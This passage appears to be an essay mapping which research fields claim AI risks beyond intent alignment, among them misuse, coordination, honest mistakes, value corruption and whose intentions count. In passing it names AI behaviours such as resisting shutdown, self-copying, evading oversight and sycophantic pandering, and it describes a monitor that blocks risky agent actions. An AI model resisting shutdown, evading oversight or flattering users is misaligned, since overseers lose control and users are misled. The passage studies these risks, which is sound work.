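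Some misuse problems also fall to law. Casper and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature for sexual images of children and images that "undress" people without consent. They think the main obstacle is getting companies to agree on safeguards and use them. Rules about that are policy work, which they leave out.

Misuse by the people who run AI companies is a weaker part of the claim. DeepMind's definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's intent. Casper and colleagues come closer to the problem. They point out that companies first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight, and that such models could analyse sensitive data or profile users. They suggest telling outside authorities more about internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds. That could help expose an executive preparing to seize power, although they present it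 mainly as a way to track automated AI research.

Coordination is divided between technical researchers and people who work on governance. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope, but they want broader agreement on safety standards so that competition doesn't drive companies to neglect safety. Casper and colleagues exclude policy research and then claim many of the tools that a policy would need. Among them are:

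- features built into computer chips that would let a country prove that it is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets;
- identities and reputation systems for AI agents, so that people can trace what an agent has done;
- tests in which researchers attack several agents working together.

This is close to the technical groundwork for regulation that Critch asked for in 2020. Casper and colleagues also argue that rival developers have reasons to cooperate on safety, as the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus do. On the government side, the Australian report covers the risks of multi-agent systems. Neither document settles how to make companies or countries slow down together, and Casper and colleagues deliberately leave that question to policy.

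### Catastrophic honest mistakes

In 2018, Christiano had no particular word for the problem of steering AI progress so that AI doesn't make catastrophic mistakes, and he put it under the very broad heading of "AI safety".

In *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, Cotra takes perfect alignment to mean only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, and argues that this isn't enough to make AI good for the world. She thinks high-stakes errors are among the problems that would remain.

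Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan but name four ways to reduce them: make the AI more capable, avoid using it where the stakes are extreme, have a "shield" check whether its actions are safe, and introduce it in stages. They also postpone risks that would first arise with superintelligence. Kosoy's example, in which a hostile simulator tricks a well-meaning superintelligence, seems to fall under both exclusions.

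Casper and colleagues say that people could lose control of AI by accident as well as through an AI's deliberate action. They want better ways to estimate the worst that a model might do, since a test that finds no disaster doesn't show that none is possible. But most of the warning signs they propose to track, such as an AI's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown or evade oversight, are signs that it might work against people. An AI that sincerely misunderstands a chemical reaction could cause a disaster without any of these abilities.

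One of their proposals would apply to both kinds of AI. A separate system with no goals of its own could estimate the probability that an agent's next action violates any plausible reading of its safety rules, and block the action if that probability is too high. Because the system evaluates the action rather than the motive, it could stop mistakes as well as deliberate violations. They present it as a way to control highly capable agents.

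Reliability researchers and researchers who study catastrophes both give some attention to catastrophic honest mistakes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for example, treats "pure malfunction" as a separate route to losing control. But reliability researchers mostly discuss everyday failures, and researchers who study catastrophes mostly discuss AIs that resist control.

### Value corruption by a well-meaning AI

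Researchers have taken up several problems that resemble value corruption. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues list influence and manipulation among the malicious uses of AI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. They also treat threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes their concern about early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

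Neither category quite covers an AI that changes H's values while trying to help. Nobody is using the AI maliciously, and H may still think as critically as ever but now want things that H would once have found appalling.

Casper and colleagues explain that training a chatbot to say things users approve of can make it sycophantic, so that it panders to their opinions, and they link this behaviour to mental health crises and suicide. They make preventing it a priority and recommend trials of AI's effects on mental health that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. Researchers can sometimes detect such effects early. In one case they cite, discussions of attachment and emotional dependence in an online forum about ChatGPT rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it.

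However, a sycophantic AI mainly reinforces what its user already thinks, whereas Dai worried that AI would change it. After recommending methods by which an AI learns its user's goals, Casper and colleagues acknowledge this harder problem in a single sentence, which mentions "unaddressed problems" in defining a person's true goals when preferences are "malleable, constructed, or incomplete". Their priorities for mental health and consumer protection include sycophancy but not this problem.

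A trial could measure whether a year with an AI assistant had changed people's values, but deciding which changes were harmful would still be a problem for philosophy. Casper and colleagues mention a possible loss of control in which AI gradually gains cultural and economic influence, but that scenario concerns a society's institutions and gives no way to judge when an individual's change of mind is a corruption. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule protecting human agency, but the rule covers only one company's models and is not a research programme.

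Security researchers take responsibility for deliberate manipulation, and safety researchers for sycophancy and dependence. Under these agendas, no one is clearly responsible for the case in which a helpful AI changes what its operator wants.

### The choice of whose intentions count

Korinek and Balwit complain that many writers say AI should do what "we" want without explaining who "we" are. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with their own term, "operator", which means whoever creates, runs and controls an AI, although different people might do each of these things. If Mark's engineers, his company and his users want different things, calling one of them the operator settles the dispute in advance.

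Korinek and Balwit assigned this choice to AI governance in 2022, and the newer technical agendas do not move it back into technical research. Shah and colleagues simply adopt the developer's intent as their standard. Casper and colleagues take validation to mean meeting the needs of "the user, developer, or society", but give no rule for cases in which those needs conflict. They describe publishing specifications or constitutions that set out acceptable behaviour as an emerging best practice for companies, which in effect leaves much of the decision with the companies.

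No field seems to take responsibility for working out who should have the last word when the user, the company and the public disagree. Companies do decide, as OpenAI did when it put its own limits above its customers' instructions. But making that choice is different from studying how people ought to make it, and a company that ranks itself first has an interest in the answer. LaCroix's question about whose interests count overlaps with this one, as does the work on fair procedures that Casper and colleagues want to see studied.

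| Problem | Field that receives it | Who claims it in recent work |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | Capability and reliability research | Casper and colleagues claim it; Shah and colleagues leave it out. |
| Moral correctness | Philosophy and political theory | LaCroix takes up whose interests count; Casper and colleagues claim the handling of disagreement. |
| Misuse | Security and law | Casper and colleagues and Shah and colleagues claim technical prevention. Policy research is outside the Singapore agenda. |
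| Coordination | Governance and the study of cooperation | The Australian government's report covers groups of agents; Casper and colleagues claim technical tools for agreements but not policy. |
| Catastrophic honest mistakes | Reliability research and research on loss of control | Partly claimed: Casper and colleagues include accidental loss of control, while Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out. |
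| Value corruption by a well-meaning AI | Philosophy, consumer protection and AI safety | Not clearly claimed: Casper and colleagues claim sycophancy but call the problem of malleable preferences unaddressed. |
| Choice of whose intentions count | AI governance, according to Korinek and Balwit | Not clearly claimed: the technical agendas assume an answer or leave it open, and companies decide in practice. |
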